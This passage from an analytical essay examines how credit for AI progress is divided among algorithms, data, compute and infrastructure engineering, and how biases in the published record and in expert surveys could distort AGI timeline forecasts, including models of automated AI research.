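| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

This is the strongest quantitative case for crediting a few named ideas. Two innovations, each known by a short name and traceable to a paper, produced 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. If the figures are accurate, a history that covers the transformer at length and later refinements only briefly divides the credit roughly correctly.

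The 88 per cent, however, is a share of algorithmic efficiency and excludes the growth in compute, which Gundlach and colleagues put at seven orders of magnitude. With that growth included, the two ideas account for about 30 per cent of the logarithmic growth in effective compute, other innovations for 4 per cent and training compute for the remaining two-thirds.

### How well the case holds up

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. By the standard rule, that LSTM took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to about 100,000 times more compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. The two named ideas still account for most of the gain in every case Gundlach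 and colleagues tried, so the ideas' share is more reliable than the total.

The total also depends on the chosen year. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post announcing an earlier version of the work, extrapolated to 2025 instead of 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, gives that earlier version's total as more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. He calls the extrapolation heroic and would like to see the experiment at larger scales, but he finds it plausible that some architectures benefit more from scale than others.

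LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues took their training recipe largely from Melis and colleagues and tuned the learning rate for each design. But researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. It also left out later recurrent designs, which might have done better.

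Counting FLOP probably understates the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because it ignores how much better the transformer suits parallel chips. Comparing training times would likely show a larger advantage. Some of the credit for that advantage belongs to the idea, and some to the engineers who built the chips and their kernels.

FLOP counts also leave out much of the work that makes a large run possible. Gundlach and colleagues say their measure misses the time and energy that FlashAttention saves, as well as the software that divides a model among many chips. It also undervalues methods that keep training stable, since an innovation that prevents a run from failing may be worth far more than its measured effect on successful runs. The team found it almost impossible, for example, to scale a transformer with the simple optimiser and large batches.

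### Bias in the estimates

Ho and colleagues assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can distort their result. A laboratory chooses its dataset after seeing how well its algorithms work, so one that is already ahead may decide that it does not need much data. An analyst who finds good models trained on small datasets will then underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to algorithmic progress.

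The bias can also run the other way. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because strong data engineering tends to accompany algorithmic knowledge. The analyst would then credit data with some of the gains from better algorithms. The model omits data engineering, which would be a cause of both the larger datasets and the better algorithms.

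In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the quality of algorithms reduced the estimated rate to 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93 per cent. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories differ.

Some evidence suggests that the actual bias makes progress look too fast. In controlled experiments, the exponent for data, $\beta$, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' estimate is about 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is $b/\beta$, so underestimating $\beta$ overstates the rate. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the estimated rate may be about nine times too high. If so, data efficiency that seemed to double every year would actually double every nine years. He stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other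 reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset.

Later estimates are mostly higher, but they vary widely. In his Epoch AI post, Ho lists central estimates from 3 to 20 times a year. His own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, though he says it could easily change. This figure includes gains from better data and from post-training, the further training that follows the initial run. Ho thinks such a rate would be hard to explain by algorithms alone, because six years of it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and their designs do not look very different.

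The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still faster rate, but for a slightly different measure, how quickly later developers matched an existing level of capability with less compute. One way of averaging the results gave a factor of about 60 a year, and the median was 16. In the full version of the post, the results for individual levels of capability range from about 2 to 30,000. A commenter objected that two unusually inefficient models had driven the result. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

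Developers can catch up quickly through distillation, in which they train a small model on the output of a larger one. The Epoch AI post cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation here looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But the small model could not exist without the larger one, so the gain also depended on the infrastructure that trained the larger model.

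Studies also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in using models, as opposed to training them, improves about threefold a year. To get this figure, the researchers measured how fast prices fell among open models, divided by the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remainder to algorithms. That remainder would include faster serving software, which is infrastructure. Byrnes thinks the remainder is mostly distillation.

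Dario Amodei's estimate of about fourfold progress a year, in his essay on compute multipliers, also includes better ways of running a model on the hardware. The same faster kernel can therefore count as compute, count as algorithmic progress or be left out, depending on the account.

| Account | What it measures | How a faster kernel counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss for a given number of parameters and tokens | As compute, if the team uses it to train a larger model or on more data |
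| Gundlach and colleagues | Operations needed to reach a given loss | Not at all |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given performance, adjusted for hardware | As algorithmic efficiency |
| Amodei | Cost of a given performance | As a compute multiplier |

The first three central estimates are a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and Amodei's is not much higher. If they measure different things, this agreement does little to confirm any of them.

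### Data work as a separate cause

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling "the remainder after compute" algorithmic progress, because much of it comes from better data. His objection is relevant to infrastructure, which includes the pipelines that collect and filter text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim experimentally. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using the different combinations of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered selection from the web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

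At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data gets about two-thirds of the credit. Filtering text at this scale is largely pipeline work, although deciding what to filter also takes research, and some filtering methods have their own names and papers.

Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would give. If the separate figures start from the same 2019 baseline, better data improves results by a factor of 12 with the old recipe but only about 4 with the new one. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. The improvements can be mostly independent in their effects on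 scores while their gains in compute still overlap.

Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long runs stable and reducing memory use. Their experiment could not measure this, because they counted operations as $6ND$ and used small models. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poor text.

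Byrnes makes a rough attempt to give infrastructure a term of its own, by looking at cost instead of FLOP. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. According to Andrej Karpathy, who created the small open model nanochat, training it to match GPT-2 costs $73, nearly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

$$600 = 6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8,$$

for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, software optimisations and better data. By this guess, optimisations account for 14 per cent of the logarithmic saving and data for 32 per cent. Byrnes presents the numbers only as a plausibility check. They also come from a model that trains in three hours on one machine with eight GPUs, where there is no large cluster to keep running.

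### How citation habits enter the data

Analysts also depend on databases, whose compilers choose which models to include. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database* describes the criteria for its widely used set of notable models. A model can qualify through state-of-the-art performance on a recognised benchmark, more than 1,000 citations, or comparable popularity or historical importance. Epoch AI also uses Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to find influential work.

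The citation rule can bring researchers' preferences into data that seem to be only about computing. A small model that introduced a popular idea can qualify because thousands of papers cite it. A model that needed a difficult training run but used familiar methods is less likely to be cited heavily, and has to qualify some other way. Schedulers, communication libraries and much other infrastructure work have no entry in the database, however often people cite them, because they are not models.

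The amount of compute assumed affects how much credit the transformer gets. Gundlach and colleagues based their 2023 figure on the growth of compute among notable models, and they note that compute grew faster for the best-performing model at each date. Ho and colleagues took 10²⁵ FLOP as the budget of a frontier model, almost 800 times Gundlach and colleagues' 2023 figure. By Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, the combined advantage of the two named ideas would be roughly ten times larger at that scale.

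Including models because of their citations might reduce the estimated importance of a famous idea if it adds many small models to the trend. The effect depends on how many models qualify through citations alone. A researcher could check it by removing those models and fitting the trend again.

Ho and colleagues' dataset has a similar filter. It includes a model only if somebody reported or measured its score on one of a few standard texts and its size and training data are public. GPT-4 could not have qualified because OpenAI withheld those details.

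### Dividing credit between complements

Better data would not fully solve the problem, because ideas and infrastructure often make each other more valuable. By a rough calculation from Gundlach and colleagues' results, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Their extrapolation implies that it would be about 1,700 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, excluding a further doubling from mixture-of-experts designs.

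Suppose a history begins with a small LSTM and ends with a large transformer. Switching to transformers would have brought a 7.9-fold gain, or 9 per cent of the logarithmic total, if the field had switched before scaling up, and a 1,700-fold gain, or 31 per cent, if it had scaled up LSTMs first. Both routes lead to the same model, and both percentages are correct. The difference, 22 per cent of the total, comes from combining the transformer with the added compute.

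Gundlach and colleagues count that joint gain as algorithmic because they compare the two designs at the larger scale. They recognise the difficulty, and suggest that growth in compute may explain much of what looks like a steady stream of new algorithms. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Some of the credit for the rise from 7.9 to 1,700 belongs to the people who made the larger runs possible, including the engineers who built the clusters.

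Credit is harder to divide when each contribution is necessary. If a model is worthless without both a new design and a reliable cluster, an analyst who measures credit by removing one at a time will give each of them all the credit. If the analyst instead adds them one at a time, the one added last gets it all.

Shapley values average over the two orders and give the design and the cluster half the credit each. The split would be the same whether the cluster took ten people or a thousand. It also depends on how the analyst divides the work, even when the model is unchanged. If the cluster's hardware and software are both essential and count separately, each of the three contributions gets a third, and infrastructure's share rises from a half to two-thirds. If the design is also counted as three indispensable ideas, infrastructure's share falls to two-fifths.

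Ho and colleagues' Shapley analysis divides credit for progress among four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Infrastructure is not one of them, so it cannot receive a share. Adding utilisation as a fifth cause would take credit mainly from more parameters and more data, but it would still give none to the engineers who kept utilisation steady while the clusters grew.

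The effect of a specific change is easier to estimate than infrastructure's overall share of progress. Raising utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent gives a laboratory 25 per cent more useful operations from the same cluster in the same time. Moving from an LSTM to a transformer saves a measurable amount of compute at a given scale. Each estimate assumes that everything else stays the same, so a historian cannot add them up to find what percentage of progress came from infrastructure.

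## How a skewed record affects forecasts

Nobody knows how much past progress came from infrastructure, but many forecasters rely on an assumption about it. Anyone predicting when AI will match people at most intellectual work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), must choose what to extrapolate. Some forecasters count the ideas that still seem to be missing, and some project the growth of compute. Others extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do, without considering what causes progress. Gaps in the published record affect these methods very differently.

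### Counting the insights still missing

Forecasts based on counting ideas depend most directly on the record. In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, produced a timeline of the major technical insights behind AI, starting in Han dynasty China. The group's interactive model uses such a list to calculate how long the rest of AI research will take. The user guesses what percentage of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made.

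The group assumed that progress comes from accumulating insights, which it defined as fundamental advances in understanding that improve capacity without using more resources. Infrastructure work fits this definition badly. FlashAttention gets more out of the same GPU, but it uses known techniques. Software that lets 100,000 chips work together helps a laboratory use more resources, so it would not qualify at all.

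A simplified version of the calculation is

$$T = \frac{n(1-f)}{f\,r},$$

where $n$ is the number of insights on the list, $f$ is the guessed share already found, $r$ is the number found each year and $T$ is the number of years left. Suppose a list has 200 insights, the forecaster thinks these are 80 per cent of the total, and researchers find four a year. The total is then 250, so 50 are missing and finding them will take 12.5 years.

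An omission that affects every period equally does not change the forecast, because it reduces the list and the rate in the same proportion. Suppose a critic adds an equally long history of the infrastructure the list leaves out, such as compilers, schedulers and data pipelines. The list grows to 400 items and the rate to eight a year. If 80 per cent complete is still the right guess, 100 items are missing and the answer is again 12.5 years.

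Omissions that grow over time do not cancel out. If laboratories become secretive and observers record only two insights a year instead of four, the forecast doubles to 25 years, even though research is going as fast as before. The missing entries also shorten the list, but after five years it would still have 190 entries instead of 200, which would lower the forecast only to about 24 years.

| Record | Insights listed | Recorded per year | Still missing | Forecast (years) |
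|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 200 | 4 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Infrastructure added for every period | 400 | 8 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Recent rate halved by secrecy | 200 | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Recent rate halved, five years of entries missing | 190 | 2 | 47.5 | 23.8 |

Better records can cause the opposite error. If historians captured half of the relevant work in the past but capture 80 per cent of it now, the recorded rate rises without any change in research, and a forecast of 12.5 years falls to 7.8.

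Even without secrecy, recent years tend to seem short of important insights, because people often need several years to recognise that an insight was important. A forecaster could leave out the last decade, but would then miss any real acceleration as the field grew.

The user's guess affects the forecast more than most of these errors do. With the original list, a guess of 70 per cent gives 21 years and a guess of 90 per cent gives less than six. No list can show which guess is right, because a list contains only what people have already found. But a skewed history could influence the guess. Someone who learned that hundreds of infrastructure problems had already been solved might decide the field was closer to its goal than the list of ideas suggested.

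### What researchers think drove progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked researchers directly about the causes of progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs:

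- researcher effort
- the fall in the cost of computation
- effort to increase the size and availability of training datasets
- funding
- progress in algorithms

On average, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen less, and least if there had been less researcher effort or less algorithmic progress. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and their estimates for the five were fairly close. Grace and colleagues see this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

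The ranking is also some evidence against the claim that the published record leads people to overrate ideas. The respondents belonged to a field whose best-known papers mostly present new methods, yet they ranked algorithms near the bottom.

However, the survey treated the inputs differently. For computing costs, "half" meant half the fall on a logarithmic scale. If computing had become 16 times cheaper, for example, respondents would have had to imagine that it became only four times cheaper, so each dollar would have bought a quarter as much computing by the end. Halving funding would only have halved what a laboratory could buy. The larger cut to computing might explain why computing costs came first.

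The inputs also overlap, since half the funding would have paid for fewer researchers and chips, and fewer researchers would have produced fewer algorithms. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question too, because Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected.

The five inputs did not include engineering, and work on datasets covers only one part of infrastructure. A respondent who thought cluster operations had been essential could express this only indirectly, perhaps by giving a high figure for researcher effort or funding. The results therefore can't show whether researchers undervalue infrastructure.

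Researchers may give a different ranking when asked about the future. In a survey published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked what might contribute most to developing human-level AI. Respondents ranked some algorithmic approaches highest, followed by computing and then data. Researchers may believe that new ideas will matter more for future progress than they did for past progress. They may also have changed their minds between the two surveys, as larger models began to do so well.

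### Who gets asked

The published record also determines whom AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that it collected authors' names from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, JMLR, none of which specialises in computer systems. An engineer who had spent years running clusters but had published nothing could not receive an invitation.

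This matters more in the latest edition of the survey, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The team believes that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have published less and less at the venues where it finds names. As laboratories become more secretive, the survey therefore includes fewer of the people who know most about unpublished work. This could bias its forecasts in either direction, depending on whether those people expect faster or slower progress than other researchers do.

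Other features of the survey affect its dates more visibly. Portfolio reports that respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 edition. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and the team can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

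Grace and colleagues also found in 2023 that forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, and their answers put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away. Others estimated the chance for fixed years, and their answers put the same chance 34 years away. An error about the causes of past progress could easily go unnoticed among differences this large.

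### Forecasts built on compute

Forecasters who start from compute do not need a list of insights. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces this approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based predictions on how many operations the human brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

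In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. She also forecast algorithmic progress and converted it into an equivalent increase in compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept this method of estimating training compute and added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research.

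Models of this kind have two main trends, and infrastructure work has to go into one or the other. In simplified form, the time remaining is

$$T = \frac{\log_{10} R}{\log_{10} g_C + \log_{10} g_A},$$

where $R$ is the factor by which effective compute still has to grow, $g_C$ is the yearly growth in training compute and $g_A$ is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose AGI requires a millionfold increase, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, so the requirement is six years away.

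Suppose also that a factor of 1.25 in the fourfold growth in compute comes from engineers raising utilisation. An analyst who called this algorithmic progress would have 3.2-fold growth in compute and 3.125-fold growth in algorithms. The product is still ten, so moving credit between ideas and infrastructure leaves the forecast at six years, as long as the analyst counts each gain once. Counting the utilisation gain under both headings would raise yearly growth to 12.5-fold and bring the date forward by about six months.

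A wrong division of credit can matter if one source of growth is about to run out. The fourfold growth in compute might consist of a 2.5-fold increase in spending, a 1.28-fold improvement in what each dollar buys and the 1.25-fold gain in utilisation. Utilisation has a ceiling, so its contribution must eventually end. If it ended now, the forecast would lengthen from six years to 6.6, compared with ten if spending stopped growing instead.

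In this example, confusing engineering with spending would be a serious mistake, much worse than forgetting that utilisation has a limit. Uncertainty about algorithms also matters more than that limit. The central estimates of algorithmic progress that Anson Ho collected range from 3 to 20 times a year, which would give dates between 5.6 and 3.2 years away.

Spending on compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached an annualised $40 billion, or slightly less, in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of that growth would take it to about $2.6 trillion a year. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing after spending slows is relying on improvements in hardware or engineering to make up the difference.

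Compute can also be an incomplete measure of how much work machines can do. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 could reflect faster software, chips better suited to running agents, or both. Someone who tracked only the number and speed of chips would have missed this extra growth.

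### Errors in opposite directions

A history organised around named ideas can make AGI seem further away. A reader who reads that each advance followed a breakthrough may expect the next advance to require another breakthrough, even if better engineering and more compute would be enough.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4 per cent said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent said current methods were enough and 26.2 per cent said they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 per cent expected to need a breakthrough for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts in many fields.

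Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the poll does not establish that most researchers hold this view about AGI. Some of the answers were also inconsistent, since about 23 of the 103 said AGI already existed but only about 20 said current methods were enough to reach it. Neither article reported why respondents expected to need a breakthrough. Histories of famous ideas may have influenced them, or they may have noticed specific weaknesses in current models.

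Counting engineering work as compute can make scaling look automatic. A chart of training compute shows each new model as a point further up a line, but it doesn't show the work of keeping larger clusters from failing. A forecaster may then extend the line as if more spending were enough to continue it. If the next cluster is much harder to run, useful compute will grow more slowly than spending, and new models will arrive later than forecast.

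Unpublished ideas can also make progress look as if it came from scaling alone. Suppose a laboratory builds a cluster ten times as large as its last one, makes a dozen small improvements to its methods and announces only the cluster. Outsiders may credit the whole gain to the cluster's size and expect the same gain from the next cluster, although the laboratory will also need another dozen improvements to achieve it.

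An analyst can avoid this mistake if the laboratory reveals how much compute it used. The analyst can then count the part of the gain that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, whatever the improvements were. Secrecy about compute is therefore worse for this kind of forecast than secrecy about ideas.

Researchers have not measured how much these errors affect real forecasts, so nobody can say whether the skewed record makes people expect AGI too late or too early. The errors may partly cancel in a forecaster who overestimates both how many breakthroughs AGI requires and how easy scaling is.

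### Extrapolating results instead of causes

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by extrapolating results. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. If the horizon is ten hours and doubles every six months, it will reach 160 hours, about a month of work, in two years.

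This calculation includes the effects of better ideas, faster kernels and secret training methods without requiring the forecaster to separate them. Forecasters can extrapolate AI companies' revenue, or how much AI speeds up programmers, in the same way. Someone who only wants to know whether a steady trend will continue for another year may not need the history of ideas and infrastructure.

The causes of a trend become important when the trend changes. In 2024, METR's time horizons began to grow roughly twice as fast. In the example, a doubling time of three months would mean reaching the 160-hour mark in one year instead of two. Which rate a forecaster should use depends on what caused the change.

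Some people credit the faster growth in time horizons to the switch to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. If that was a single large improvement, growth may return to its earlier pace. Others think that AI had begun to speed up AI research, in which case growth might continue to accelerate. If the cause was increased spending, the faster growth would last only while companies could afford it. Time horizons alone cannot show which explanation is right, and public papers may not help much either if the decisive improvements were private.

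Each measure of results also has to reflect the ability that the forecaster cares about. A commenter on the forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects to treating rising revenue as a sign of AGI, since AI that is useful only for narrow purposes could also make a lot of money. The objection is sound, and revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. The same commenter regards METR's graph as debunked, but that is not a good enough reason to ignore the trend, because an imperfect measure can still show that systems are improving.

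Estimates of how much AI speeds up work have a different weakness, because people are poor judges of it. METR (2026) reports that people in an early 2025 study overestimated the effect of AI on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. In a later survey, METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the change in the value of their work than any other group surveyed. METR suspects this was because its staff had the earlier result in mind. A forecast based on programmers' own estimates could therefore be wrong even if the forecaster understood the history perfectly.

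### When AI does the research

Attribution matters most in forecasts of AI that automates AI research. People who make these forecasts cannot simply extend a past trend, because they expect the process behind it to change. They have to estimate which parts of the work AI could take over and how much the remaining parts would slow progress.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how much the speed of AI takeoff depends on what progress consists of. If progress consists of many tasks, early AI systems speed up a few of them, later systems speed up more, and progress accelerates gradually. If instead a single key insight separates current systems from true intelligence, AI could go from far below human level to human level or beyond as soon as someone finds that insight. A history that credits each advance to one brilliant idea makes a sudden takeoff easier to imagine.

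Davidson's model takes the gradual view. It divides research on software and hardware into many tasks and forecasts their automation. A simplified version shows why the division of labour matters. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

Suppose that developing a better model is 40 per cent work on ideas and 60 per cent engineering, and that the two can't be done at the same time. A forecaster who relies on published papers believes the split is 80 per cent ideas and 20 per cent engineering. AI then makes one kind of work ten times faster.

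| What AI makes ten times faster | Speed-up the forecaster expects | Actual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Work on ideas | 3.6 | 1.6 |

A forecaster who overlooks engineering can underestimate or overestimate how much AI systems can accelerate research. The forecast will be too low if the systems are better at writing and repairing software than at choosing research questions, and far too high if they can propose good ideas but cannot keep a cluster running.

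Actual projects are less rigid, because people work on ideas and engineering at the same time and a laboratory can move staff to whichever is slowing it down. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. If waiting took 30 per cent of a project and AI could not shorten it, finishing everything else instantly would make the project only 3.3 times as fast.

Contributor lists give a rough estimate of infrastructure's share of the work, which forecasters would otherwise have to guess. Infrastructure workers made up 20 per cent of the people credited on GPT-4, or 45 per cent if everyone who worked on data is included. If these percentages matched the division of work, making infrastructure work ten times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.2 using the first figure and 1.7 using the second. But headcount is a poor measure of time spent. Laboratories could provide much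 better evidence by recording how many hours their staff spend on each kind of task and which tasks delay the next training run.

Forecasters also have to decide how far more research effort would help if compute did not increase. A common simple assumption is that the rate of progress is proportional to

$$L^{a}\,C^{1-a},$$

where $L$ is research effort, $C$ is compute and $a$ is between zero and one. A high value of $a$ means that progress depends mainly on research effort, so a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers would move much faster. A low value means that those researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

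Answers to the AI Impacts question about researcher effort could provide an estimate of $a$. If halving effort would have slowed progress by 20 per cent, $a$ is about 0.32, and multiplying effort by ten would roughly double the rate of progress. If halving effort would have slowed progress by 40 per cent, $a$ is about 0.74, and the same tenfold increase would raise the rate more than fivefold. A modest disagreement about how much effort mattered in the past therefore leads to a large disagreement about the effect of automation. The survey answers are too unreliable to settle which value is right, and a tenfold increase is well outside the range that respondents considered.

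It is also unclear whether effort can be separated from compute. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale suggests that some discoveries help only laboratories with enough compute to use them. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might find many ideas but be unable to test the ones that matter at the frontier. They might also find ways to get more from the same chips, as the FlashAttention team did. To predict which effect would be larger, a forecaster needs to know how past improvements depended on both engineering and scale.

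Changes to a forecasting model can move its predicted dates by years. The forum version of the AI Futures Project's update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), says that improvements to the project's model moved the median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, mostly because of a better treatment of automated AI research. The improvements changed the forecasters' views more than new empirical evidence had.

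Experts can disagree about what the same test results imply. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict how far AI progress would accelerate and how society would change in several hypothetical situations. METR ran the survey because people still disagreed significantly about how to interpret measurements of AI's research ability. Some expected automation of AI research to transform the economy, while others doubted its effects would be so dramatic. A complete list of past breakthroughs would not resolve that disagreement, because it would not show how long each one took to implement or how much of the work AI could now do.
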